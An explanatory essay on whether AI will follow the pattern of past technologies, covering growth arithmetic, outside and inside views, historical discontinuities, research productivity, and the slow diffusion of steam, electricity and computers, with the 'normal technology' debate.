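# Will AI follow the pattern of past technologies? The dispute over forecasting from history

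## What it means to forecast AI from history

Forecasting AI from history means using the record of earlier technologies, and of the economies that adopted them, to judge how much and how fast AI will change the world. People disagree sharply about what that record supports. Many economists expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity and computers did. Other writers reply that the steady growth of the past two centuries is historically unusual, and that a few events broke from earlier trends, especially the adoption of farming and the Industrial Revolution.

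A forecaster who wants to know how different ordinary life will be in 2050 has no data from that year, so she has to find something in the past that she has reason to think will carry over. One simple method is to look back as far as she wants to look forward. To forecast 2050 from 2026, she would look back 24 years, to 2002. A household in a rich country then had a car, a fridge, a television and quite possibly a mobile phone and an internet connection, but no app store or chatbot. If change continues at about that pace, a visitor from today would recognise homes in 2050 but find some of the devices and habits in them puzzling.

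That is a respectable forecast, but it assumes that the next 24 years will resemble the last 24. It relies on a rule of thumb we can call the stability heuristic, which is that future technological change will resemble recent change.

### Three readings of the stability heuristic

"Resemble" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about AI often slide from one to another without noticing.

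Forecasting AI from history can mean expecting the *level* to persist, so that life stays roughly as it is. For most of human history this was a good forecast. *Technology over the long run* (Our World in Data, 2023) points out that the technologies people got used to in childhood were still central to their lives in old age, and that several thousand years separated the inventions of agriculture, writing and the wheel. A peasant in 1300 who expected his grandchildren to plough and spin much as he did would have been right. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, lists the Black Death among the events that come closest to a historical rupture. It arrived in 1347, made labour scarce and upset the social order, but peasants' tools stayed much the same. Nobody in a modern economy can rely on the level persisting in this way. The Wright brothers first flew in 1903 and astronauts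 landed on the moon 66 years later, so many people lived to see both.

A forecaster might instead assume that the *rate* of change persists, so that things keep changing at about the pace of recent decades. The comparison of 2026 with 2002 makes this assumption. Scientific American's *What a Science Fiction Writer Knows about Predicting the Future* gives the method its usual name, straight-line extrapolation. In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky describes how the world looks to someone who relies on it, a view he calls "Business As Usual" and does not share. To that person, 2019 was pretty similar to 2018, noticeably different from 2010, and hugely but not crazily different from 1980. In this view, there is always something new to adapt to, and someone who takes a few extra years to adapt can usually get away with it.

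Or the *pattern* might persist, with a new technology spreading and paying off in the way that earlier ones did. This claim is about how a single technology develops, and it need not involve any figure for the overall pace of change. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* relies on it when it warns against reading much into early findings, since previous technological revolutions showed up in economic data only years or decades later, once businesses had adapted. The economist Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, writes that electricity and computers each changed the economy over about 50 years. The slow part is diffusion, the spread of a technology into ordinary use together with the reorganisation of work that it requires. If a forecaster gives AI the same 50 years, starting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, then 2050 falls a little past the halfway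 mark. Starting ten years earlier puts 2050 three-quarters of the way through, and the pattern itself does not show which start is correct.

A person today can forecast from the past rate of economic growth or from the past pattern of slow diffusion, and one may hold without the other. Jones thinks AI could spread gradually, as electricity did, and still eventually raise the growth rate of the economy well above anything on record. It is also conceivable that firms will take up AI within five years, far faster than they took up electric motors, while the economy as a whole keeps growing at its old pace because something other than AI is holding it back. So evidence that AI is spreading unusually fast counts against the pattern, but it does not by itself show that overall growth will speed up.

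A technology that spreads slowly can still have large effects. Jones predicts that AI will change much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

### Growth rates and doubling times

Much of the dispute turns on rates of economic growth, and the arithmetic is short. An economy that grows at a constant rate *g* will after *t* years be (1 + *g*)^*t* times its starting size. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for *t* gives the doubling time:

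*t* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

A quantity that grows at 2 per cent a year doubles in 35 years. For low rates, dividing 70 by the percentage gives the approximate doubling time. The table applies the formula to five rates and projects growth at each one to 2050.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size of economy in 2050 (2026 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 690 years | 1.02 |
| 2% | 35 years | 1.6 |
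| 3.5% | 20 years | 2.3 |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 79 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 543 |

The top row is an invented economy that grows too slowly for anyone living in it to notice. Two per cent is the figure cited most often in arguments about AI. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), US income per person has grown at about that rate since 1870, while electric light, aircraft, antibiotics and the internet arrived. The bottom two rows show what people mean by explosive growth, which is world output growing many times faster than it does today.

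An economy that grows by a constant percentage adds a larger amount each year. If its size is 100 and it grows by 2 per cent, it adds 2 in the first year; once it has doubled, the same 2 per cent adds 4. On an ordinary chart the line bends upwards, but economists usually use a ratio scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples and steady growth appears as a straight line. A reader could mistake that straight line for a sign that little is changing, when only the growth rate is constant. Over a century this mistake becomes serious. *The limits to explosive growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, cites the historian Ian Morris, who notes that growth of 3.5 per cent a year for another hundred years would make the world economy about 30 times bigger. Morris argues that the resources people now use could not support such an economy, so "really profound things have to happen"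 merely for growth to continue as before.

The 3.5 per cent figure is for the whole world, and it is higher than 2 per cent because it includes catch-up growth. Poor countries can grow very fast, as China has, by adopting methods that richer countries have already worked out. Frontier growth is the growth of output per person in the richest economies, which have no one ahead of them to copy and must find new methods. Karnofsky takes 2 per cent as a decent guess for frontier growth, and the US data he checked gave between 2.05 and 2.5 per cent a year, depending on the starting date. His figures are for total output, which also rises with population, whereas Jones's 2 per cent is for income per person. The frontier figure is more useful for forecasting how new technology affects growth, because a burst of world growth may only reflect the spread of old technology to new places.

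A technology can also raise either the level of output or its growth rate. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as an example of the first. Productivity grew faster while people were adopting it. Once everyone had it, output per hour stayed higher, but its growth returned to the earlier rate. Suppose a technology adds 10 per cent to output over ten years in an economy that otherwise grows at 2 per cent. Growth runs at about 3 per cent for that decade and then returns to 2, and the economy remains 10 per cent larger than it would have been without the technology. If growth instead stayed at 3 per cent, the economy would be about 40 per cent larger than without the technology after 35 years and about twice as large after 70, with the gap still widening. "AI will boost growth" can mean either of these, and the two would look the same in the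 statistics during the first decade.

### The outside view and the inside view

A forecaster who appeals to what earlier technologies did is taking what psychologists call the outside view. The term comes from the work of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and Kahneman explains it in *Beware the ‘inside view’* with a mistake of his own. In the 1970s he led a team in Israel that was writing a school textbook on judgement and decision making. After about a year he asked each member to write down how long the rest of the work would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox, who had just given an optimistic estimate himself, said that about 40 per cent had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken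 more than ten. Kahneman's team finished eight years later.

The optimistic estimates came from the inside view, which means forecasting from the particulars of the case, here the chapters already written and the plan for the rest. Fox's second answer came from the outside view, which means forecasting from the record of similar cases. The other curriculum teams were his reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the one in question. The 40 per cent failure rate was a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred within the class. Kahneman recommends starting from the base rate and then adjusting for what is special about the case. He also says that the close match in his own story was surely a fluke and proves nothing. His argument for the outside view is general, but it requires the forecaster to have chosen the reference class properly. That is fairly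 easy for a textbook, but forecasters dispute which past cases belong in the reference class for AI.

A similar contrast appears within AI forecasting. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, describes two common methods. Some people extend the trend in what AI systems have been able to do. Others reason from first principles, for instance from the capabilities and resource use of the human brain, or from how much training data exists in a given field. The second method is plainly an inside view. The first is harder to classify, because it ignores the mechanism but does not draw on a set of similar cases the way Fox did. People often call it an outside view anyway, and LessWrong's *Inside/Outside View* notes that the term is now used more broadly than it originally was. Someone who claims the outside view on AI may therefore have a reference class in mind or only a trend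 line.

### General-purpose and transformative technologies

AI may be a general-purpose technology. Such technologies are used across most of the economy, keep improving, and prompt further inventions. Electricity is an example because it lit houses, then drove factory machinery, and later made radio and computing possible. Wide adoption alone is not enough, so the light bulb does not qualify even though many people bought one.

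Transformative AI would be AI with an effect on society comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. This is a much more demanding standard, because Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world* recognises only those two transformations of that size in human history. The definition concerns an AI's effects and sets no requirement for its abilities. Chess programs have been far better than any human player for well over a decade, with little effect outside chess. A system that fell short of people in many respects might still transform society if it sped up invention enough. Some researchers prefer a numerical test. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a widely cited report on when such AI might arrive, defines it as software that brings the growth of world output to 20 to 30 per cent a year, the bottom two rows of the table above.

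The classes overlap. Our World in Data treats farming and machine manufacturing as especially significant general-purpose technologies. So a forecaster who calls AI a general-purpose technology could be predicting either something like electricity, which spread without lifting US growth above its trend, or something like the Industrial Revolution.

### Who holds which position

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) divide participants in the dispute into "transformationalists", who expect AI to alter society profoundly, and "skeptics", who for various reasons do not. They argue that the two camps disagree more about history, including how far back a forecaster should look, than about the technology. They also describe three paths that people expect technology to take, depending on how quickly bottlenecks multiply. Bottlenecks are tasks or inputs that limit total output however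 much the others improve. The result is stagnation if bottlenecks multiply faster than innovations, steady growth if they multiply at the same rate, and runaway growth if they multiply more slowly.

Among transformationalists, the inventor Ray Kurzweil believes that technological progress as a whole is exponential and will fuse human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks superintelligent machines are likely but not certain. Karnofsky compares a chart of the world economy since 1950 with one that begins in 5000 BC. He thinks current growth is too fast to last and wants people to prepare for stagnation, explosive growth or collapse.

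Among the doubters, the forecaster Theodore Modis argues that the growth Kurzweil describes follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, and that Kurzweil has mistaken its steep middle for growth without a ceiling. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, regard AI as a normal technology that will take decades to spread. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects modest gains and declines to forecast more than ten years ahead. Margaret Boden, a philosopher who wrote about AI for decades, went further and doubted that such long-range predictions were worth much.

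A few people fit neither camp. Jones expects very large changes that arrive slowly. Makrehchi expects most uses of AI to follow the course of earlier technologies, with a small chance of a break that existing institutions could not handle.

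## The case for expecting steady change to continue

People who expect AI to follow the pattern of recent decades usually start from the fact that US output per person has grown at 2 per cent a year since 1870. Conversable Economist's *The Remarkable Steadiness of US Economic Growth* (2023) reproduces a ratio-scale chart that Jones prepared for the Jackson Hole symposium, in which output per person moves a little above and below the 2 per cent line.

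Over so long a period, a small difference in the growth rate would have made a large difference to the result. Output per person that grows by 2 per cent a year for 150 years ends up almost 20 times as large, compared with 9 times at 1.5 per cent and about 41 times at 2.5 per cent. An economist in 1929 who fitted a straight line to the logarithm of US output per person since 1880 and extended it to 1987 would have missed the true figure by only about 5 per cent, without knowing anything about the Depression, the Second World War, antibiotics or the computer.

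### How steady growth has been

The deepest departure from the line is the Great Depression, when output per person fell by nearly a fifth in four years. It had passed its old peak by 1939. Other departures were shallower but lasted longer. Motahar (2025), in *U.S. Economic Growth*, gives these averages from official data:

| Period | Growth of US output per person (% a year) |
|---|---|
| 1951–60 | 1.80 |
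| 1961–70 | 2.96 |
| 1971–80 | 2.04 |
| 1981–90 | 2.13 |
| 1991–2000 | 2.19 |
| 2001–10 | 0.82 |
| 2011–20 | 1.20 |
| 2021–25 | 2.48 |
| 1947–2025 | 1.96 |

Growth was within about 0.2 percentage points of 2 per cent in four of the seven full decades, but well above it in the 1960s and well below it in the first two decades of this century. It is steady only when averaged over a long period, and a forecast for 2050 covers just 24 years. Growth over those years could vary widely and still count as normal. Americans would be about 60 per cent richer by 2050 if output per person grew at 2 per cent a year, a third richer at the 1.21 per cent that Motahar gives for 2007 to 2025, and twice as rich at the rate of the 1960s.

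The early part of the line is also less certain than the rest. Official US estimates begin in 1929, according to Rhode and Sutch's *Estimates of National Product Before 1929*, so the first six decades rest on scholars' reconstructions. Starting in 1870 also raises the average. Using the economist Angus Maddison's historical data, the blog Nintil puts average growth at 1.95 per cent a year from 1870 but 1.76 per cent from 1800. Even in the United States, growth was not always close to 2 per cent. According to *Notes and Comments on Long-run Historical U.S. Economic Growth*, output per person grew by only 0.95 per cent a year between 1790 and 1840.

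### Why AI might fit the trend

The defenders' main argument is that great inventions appeared throughout this period and none of them visibly raised the long-run growth rate. Jones adds, in a passage that Conversable Economist quotes, that many of these inventions also automated part of the work of research, for example through better scientific instruments. Earlier technologies therefore helped to invent other things without visibly raising the growth rate, yet people who expect AI to speed up growth often give this same ability as a reason.

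Computing is the most striking case. According to Jones, a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s. Someone who knew in 1970 about this increase might well have forecast that most workers would be obsolete by now, and would have been less accurate than someone who assumed the existing trend would continue. Jones's explanation is that production has weak links, another term for bottlenecks. For example, a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting, even though a computer can do the inversion almost instantly.

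An economy may need a supply of major inventions just to keep growing at 2 per cent, and AI may be the next one. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), from ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, takes a similar view. US output per hour of work grew by 2.3 per cent a year from 1947 to 2007 and has grown by 1.6 per cent a year since. ITIF's preferred explanation is that general-purpose technologies emerge, come into full use and are eventually exhausted, so growth slows until another arrives. If that is right, AI could be a great success and still only restore the growth rate of the 1990s.

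Some defenders go further and deny that AI is very new. ITIF's *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* traces AI's ideas to Alan Turing's work on algorithms in the 1930s and the mathematics of neural networks in the 1940s, and credits recent advances to more data and cheaper computing. It argues that AI probably won't match the effect of electricity, and that people will probably manage its risks as they managed earlier ones, by adjusting rules and practices as they go. The business historians interviewed in the World Economic Forum's *Our world is changing* are also skeptical of claims that change is accelerating. Chris McKenna of Oxford says people made the same claim in 1900, 1920, 1940, 1960, 1980 and 2000.

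The long history of AI's ideas is weaker evidence for steady change than the growth record, because a technology can improve gradually for years and still have a sudden effect when it becomes good enough for a new use. Researchers can try to count how often this happens.

### How often technologies jump

National output combines the effects of thousands of technologies, so a sudden jump in one of them could easily go unnoticed in the total. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for such jumps in 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest structure, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the firing rate of guns. It offered a bounty for suggestions, and people suggested cases where they suspected a jump. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) therefore treats the results as, at best, an upper limit on how common jumps are.

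The researchers extended each trend forward from its past, as a straight line or an exponential curve, and asked how many years of progress at the old rate each new record represented. They counted ten years or more as a discontinuity and a hundred or more as a large one. Grace called a discontinuity robust if, in her judgement, it lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Ten events were both large and robust:

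- the Pyramid of Djoser (2650 BC)
- the steamship *Great Eastern* (1858)
- the first and second transatlantic telegraphs (1858 and 1866)
- the Paris Gun, a German long-range cannon (1918)
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight (1919)
- the George Washington Bridge (1931)
- nuclear weapons (1945)
- the intercontinental ballistic missile (1958)
- a ceramic superconductor that worked at a far higher temperature than earlier ones (1987)

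Four of the ten concern how fast something could cross the Atlantic, and the flight of 1919 shows why. The first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of a fast ocean liner, but it could cover only hundreds of feet. Aeroplanes then got steadily faster and flew further. This didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until an aeroplane could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping, and by then it was about four times as fast as the best ship. Someone could have predicted the jump from the progress of aeroplanes, but not from the crossing record alone.

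Many of the jumps were in a single feature of a product, such as its size or speed, and improved its overall value much less. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. The first nuclear weapons were thousands of times as powerful as TNT by weight, whereas no earlier explosive had been much more than twice as powerful. It is unclear, though, whether nuclear weapons were a cheaper way to produce an explosion. The survey found no discontinuities in the measures that accounted for cost as well as performance. This helps explain how technologies can improve suddenly while the economy grows smoothly, though there were only three such measures, which is very few.

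Large robust discontinuities occurred at an average rate of 0.1 per cent a year for each trend, which gives a trend about a 2.4 per cent chance of one between now and 2050. The chance for a modern technology may be higher, because the average covers some very long histories and most of the discontinuities came after 1800. Though rare, discontinuities accounted for about 14 per cent of all the progress in the average trend. They also tended to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in their rate at some point, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect further fast progress rather than a return to the old trend.

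The results also depend on which curve researchers fit to past data. The size of warships had been growing at an increasing rate before 1858. If they had fitted a hyperbolic curve to that growth, the *Great Eastern* would have been 11 to 13 years ahead of the trend instead of about 400. But that curve implied ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s, and apparently no one built a larger ship than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

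Only two of the trends came from AI, and neither had a large jump. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a result four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the program that made neural networks famous for recognising images, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Both cases predate chatbots, and they measure what AI could do, so they provide little evidence about its effect on the economy.

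### What kept growth steady

A forecaster who extends the 2 per cent line is assuming that whatever produced it will go on working. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Growth here means growth in total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Research productivity is the amount of growth per researcher. If it were constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep the economy growing at the same rate for ever.

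In the US data, however, the amount of research has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3 per cent a year, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. These changes nearly cancelled out, so growth in total factor productivity has fallen by only a little under half. The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades, a regularity known as Moore's Law, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity also fell by about 5 per cent a year for crop yields, and in more than 85 per cent of the firms in the study.

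The measure of research is rough. It divides spending on "intellectual property products" by the earnings of college-educated men. That spending includes films and music as well as laboratory work, and the measure leaves out research done abroad. Bloom and colleagues argue that reasonable changes to the method would not alter the basic result, and they are probably right because the decline is so large.

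A forecaster who extends the straight line is therefore also assuming that research effort will keep growing. In a passage from the paper's 2020 version, quoted by EdCentral, the economists say that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years just to keep output per person growing at a constant rate. At that pace, research effort would have to rise about 3.6-fold between 2026 and 2050.

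A little algebra shows how a steady line can come out of this. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use a standard equation in which *A* is the level of technology and *I* is the investment in research:

growth rate of *A* ∝ *I*^λ / *A*^φ

As technology advances, *A*^φ gets larger and further progress gets harder. The growth rate can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which requires:

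growth rate of *A* = (λ/φ) × growth rate of *I*

Erdil and Besiroglu take a value of about 0.32 for λ/φ from the work of Bloom and colleagues. At that value, research growth of 4.3 per cent a year improves technology by about 1.4 per cent a year. The calculation shows that growth can be steady because research effort has grown steadily, without any law that fixes growth at 2 per cent. It does not test the theory, because the 0.32 comes from much the same history.

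A defender can fairly reply that research effort has risen for some eighty years and may continue to. But it has grown much faster than the population, and the share of people who do research cannot rise for ever. If research effort stopped growing, economic growth would gradually fade. If AI could do the work of researchers, effort might grow far faster than 4.3 per cent a year and economic growth could speed up, as Erdil and Besiroglu argue. The theory that best explains steady growth therefore also gives reasons why growth might slow down or speed up.

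### Rules that are almost always right

Scott Alexander's essay "Heuristics That Almost Always Work", on his blog Astral Codex Ten, objects to such rules even when their record is excellent. He imagines a security guard at a shop that almost nobody wants to rob. Whenever the guard hears a noise, it turns out to be the wind, so he stops checking. He is right 99.9 per cent of the time but useless, because the shop could replace him with a rock with "there are no robbers" written on it. Alexander makes the same criticism of a futurist who says that every technology announced as world-changing will change nothing.

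Another of his stories shows how such a rule can spread through a profession. A volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting in any year, and the queen of the island employs experts to warn her. Some study the lava and occasionally raise a false alarm, while others secretly follow the rule that the volcano is not erupting. The queen promotes the second group because they keep being right. After 500 years they are her only advisers, and they reassure her until the volcano kills everyone. At those odds, experts who followed the rule would have about a 61 per cent chance of being right every year for 500 years.

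Alexander worries mainly about false confidence. A queen who is 99.9 per cent sure may become 99.999 per cent sure after several experts agree with her, even though they all used the same rule she did. The same can happen with growth forecasts. If ten economists predict 2 per cent because they have all seen the same chart, a forecaster who hears from all ten learns little more than she would from the chart alone.

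The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Rock is Strong* that many of these rocks are worth having. One of Alexander's characters is a doctor who tells every patient to take two aspirin. Mowshowitz works out that she might see 160,000 patients in a career and miss three cancers, one of them untreatable. He weighs the two deaths she could have prevented against the needless tests and treatment she spared other patients. He also denies that the futurist, who always says no, would have a good record, because large changes are more common than burglaries at a pillow shop. The futurist would have been wrong about cars and aeroplanes.

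False alarms can do serious harm. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a nursing home in a hurricane's path. If the staff evacuate, some residents will almost surely die who would have lived had they stayed, so after a few false alarms people understandably stop listening. ITIF's essay on AI as evolution similarly argues that fears of a revolution do not justify stringent regulation.

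In the simplest case, a precaution that would fully prevent a disaster is worth taking when the probability of the disaster, multiplied by the loss, exceeds the cost of the precaution. If the probability is 1 in 1,000, the loss has to be more than 1,000 times the cost. If the lava has changed colour and the probability is now 1 in 20, the loss only has to be more than 20 times the cost. Mowshowitz's defence of the rock assumes that its owner will notice when something is plainly wrong, as a guard would on hearing glass break. Someone who relies on steady growth to forecast AI therefore has to decide what evidence would show that steady growth is no longer a reliable guide.

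## The comparison with steam, electricity and computers

An economy's growth record shows little about the effect of any one invention, so people who expect AI to change the world slowly also look at how particular technologies spread. Steam engines, electric motors and computers each took decades to change how people worked. Historians know a good deal about why, and forecasters can check whether the same reasons apply to AI.

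The best-known version of this argument is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a "normal" technology can have very large effects, as long as they take decades to arrive.

### Why capable AI may spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor start from a standard theory of how innovations spread, which separates invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention produces a new method or capability, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation turns that capability into a product. They divide diffusion into early adoption, when individual users learn what the product is good for, and adaptation, when organisations and laws change around it. Narayanan illustrates this with software in slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*. The language model is the invention,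 a code editor built on it is the product, and the early adopters are individuals who use the editor to make simple apps.

Each stage moves at its own speed because different things hold it back. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, took only a few hours to become better than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which produced better data. That loop took over two decades because a mistake on a real road can kill someone. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, quotes the passage in which they draw this contrast. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a tool from the medical-software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases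 and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

Adaptation can be slower still, because it often requires many people to agree on a change. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue that both the benefits and the risks of AI arise when it is deployed. A model that can recognise tumours neither helps nor harms a patient until a hospital uses it, and the hospital, its regulator and its insurer can all influence how it is used. They conclude that people should worry less about how fast AI improves and more about how it is used.

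*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published that September, explains what Narayanan and Kapoor are not claiming. They do not predict that AI will stop improving, and they expect its effects to come slowly even if it keeps improving rapidly. When some readers came round to their view because GPT-5, OpenAI's new model, had disappointed them, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that one weak release was no evidence for it. They also do not claim that the effects will be mild or predictable. Most observers failed to foresee how many people would treat chatbots as companions, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised. Narayanan and Kapoor also decline to describe the world of 2035 or 2045. Someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, they write, could usefully have thought about what an industrial world would be like, but could not have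 predicted computers.

They describe the core of their thesis as a long causal chain between a new capability and its effect on society. They accept that many readers find this almost tautological, and it is hard to disagree with. But forecasting that the effects will take decades requires a stronger premise, that better AI will not quickly remove the obstacles along the chain. Their main evidence for this premise is the history of earlier technologies.

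### Electric motors and the redesigned factory

Almost everyone in this debate uses the example of electricity. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet Devine (1983) found in *From Shafts to Wires* that steam engines still provided about 80 per cent of the power for driving machinery around 1900. Electric motors reached a similar share only in 1929, 45 years after their first use in a factory.

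The economic historian Paul David (1990) wrote in *The Dynamo and the Computer* that an observer in 1900 might have seen dynamos, the machines that generate electricity, "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". He was adapting the economist Robert Solow's remark about computers. Productivity growth in Britain and the United States had slowed markedly between 1890 and 1913, as electricity was spreading.

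David's explanation begins with the layout of a steam-powered factory, where one large engine turned a system of shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. History News Network describes how owners stacked their factories on several floors around the engine and placed machines according to how much power each one needed, even if workers then had to carry materials back and forth. Many owners who bought electricity only replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. They kept the shafts, the belts and the building, and productivity barely improved.

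David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe how factories moved first to "group drive", in which each motor turned a shorter shaft for a group of machines. The large gains came with "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. Owners could then put up lighter, single-storey buildings, since the walls no longer had to support heavy shafts. They could also arrange the machines in the order that materials passed through them, and change one department without shutting down the whole plant.

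Owners had good reasons to wait. Their old factories still worked, so replacing them just to save some power was unprofitable. Grid electricity also became much cheaper only after about 1914, as utilities built large central power stations and connected them over wider areas. The cause was partly political, because the utilities had largely escaped regulation by town governments and could raise money for regional networks. Electricity's share of factory power then rose from just over 50 per cent in 1919 to nearly 80 per cent in 1929. Total factor productivity in US manufacturing, which had grown by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, grew by more than 5 per cent a year during the 1920s. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which is consistent with a shared cause.

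The industries adopting electricity also all faced higher wages. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s the hourly wage of industrial workers had risen 50 to 70 per cent relative to other prices. This gave employers a strong reason to get more out of each worker just as unit drive made it possible. David and Wright argue that the two changes together caused the surge in productivity. If they are right, the forty-year delay depended partly on how long old factories lasted and when labour became expensive, and there is no reason to expect a delay of the same length for AI.

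### Steam and computers

Steam took even longer. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much it added each year to the growth of British output per worker. His method, called growth accounting, weights the growth of each kind of capital by its share of national income:

contribution of steam engines = (their income share × growth of steam power per worker) + gains from cheaper steam power

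Between 1850 and 1870, for example, steam engines earned about 1.2 per cent of national income and steam power per worker grew by 5.2 per cent a year, which gives 0.06 percentage points of growth. Falling costs added another 0.06 and railways 0.26, for a total of 0.38. The table compares his results with figures for information technology in the United States, which he took from the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel.

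| Technology | Period | Contribution to labour productivity growth (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| Steam, Britain | 1800–30 | 0.02 |
| Steam, Britain | 1830–50 | 0.20 |
| Steam, Britain | 1850–70 | 0.38 |
| Steam, Britain | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Information technology, US | 1974–90 | 0.68 |
| Information technology, US | 1991–95 | 0.87 |
| Information technology, US | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

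James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but steam did not catch up with water as a source of power in Britain until 1830. Even then, steam engines made up about 1.5 per cent of the country's capital. Early engines worked at low pressure and burned so much coal that a water wheel was often cheaper. High-pressure engines needed 60 per cent less coal than Watt's for the same power, but they were not economical in textile mills until better boilers appeared in the 1840s. Much of the delay with steam therefore came from the engine itself, whereas electric motors already worked well and factory owners were slow to reorganise around them.

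In 2003, Crafts estimated that Watt's steam engine had its main effect on productivity about 80 years after its invention. The journal version, Crafts (2004), puts the peak at about a hundred years. Either could be right, since steam raised productivity most between 1850 and 1870, a period that began 81 years after the patent and ended 101 years after it. His estimates leave out benefits that the owners of steam engines did not capture, such as any advantage factories gained from being able to cluster in cities. He argues that these benefits were negligible before 1850 but may have been important afterwards. If so, counting them would make steam's effect larger but no earlier.

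The delays have been getting shorter. Crafts gives about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity, while the surge from information technology began about 25 years after the first microprocessor in 1971. He wondered whether the real puzzle about computers was why people had expected so much of them so soon. A forecaster who expects AI to take 40 years, as electricity did, should explain why the trend towards shorter delays won't continue. But three cases are too few to establish a trend, and the dates are partly a matter of choice.

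*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) compares the early stages of several technologies instead. It counts 14 years from the breakthrough to a usable product for electricity, six for computing (from the microprocessor to the first home computers in 1977) and six for AI (from AlexNet in 2012 to GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019). Computing and AI each took about four more years to go from a usable product to one that became a mass standard. By this measure, AI has developed quickly but no faster than the computer. The result depends heavily on treating GPT-2 as the first usable product, though few people outside research ever used it.

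### Why productivity can dip before it rises

*The Productivity J-Curve*, by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021), explains why a useful technology might at first make productivity look worse. Firms that adopt it must also retrain staff, redesign their work and collect data. These investments are valuable, but official statistics count few of them as output.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. It takes ten of them off production to reorganise the work around a new technology. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity falls by 10 per cent, although the ten workers are building something useful. When they return to production, the 100 workers make 120 units a year. Measured productivity rises by a third in one year, even though the firm is only 20 per cent more productive than when it started. On a chart, productivity dips and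 then climbs above its old level, roughly like a letter J. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the hidden investments connected with computer hardware and software would make US total factor productivity in 2017 about 16 per cent higher than the official figure.

The J-curve supports Brookings' warning against reading much into early findings. According to an article published by the IMF (2025), AI had so far added only modestly to productivity. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) records that people who expect AI to spread quickly also appeal to the lag.

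A technology that never produces large gains would also start with weak results. To distinguish it from one whose gains come late, a forecaster needs evidence that firms are reorganising. Spending on AI does not show that they are. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* cites figures that put private investment in AI in the United States at $109 billion in 2024 and $286 billion in 2025, but a factory owner in 1900 could also have spent heavily on electricity and kept his old shafts and belts.

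### The case that AI is abnormal

The AI Futures Project is the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people. It disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about self-improvement. The group expects that within two to ten years AI will be good enough at research to produce better AI, which will then do research faster still. Electric motors didn't design better electric motors, so if AI can design better AI, the past may be a poor guide to its capabilities, including its ability to overcome whatever slows its adoption.

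The AI Futures Project also argues that AI needs much less new equipment than electricity did. A doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask whether she has missed anything, without her hospital buying or installing any software. AI is general and humanlike enough that people can consult it within their existing work, much as a lawyer consults a paralegal. The group accepts that factories are harder, since they may need robots and new layouts.

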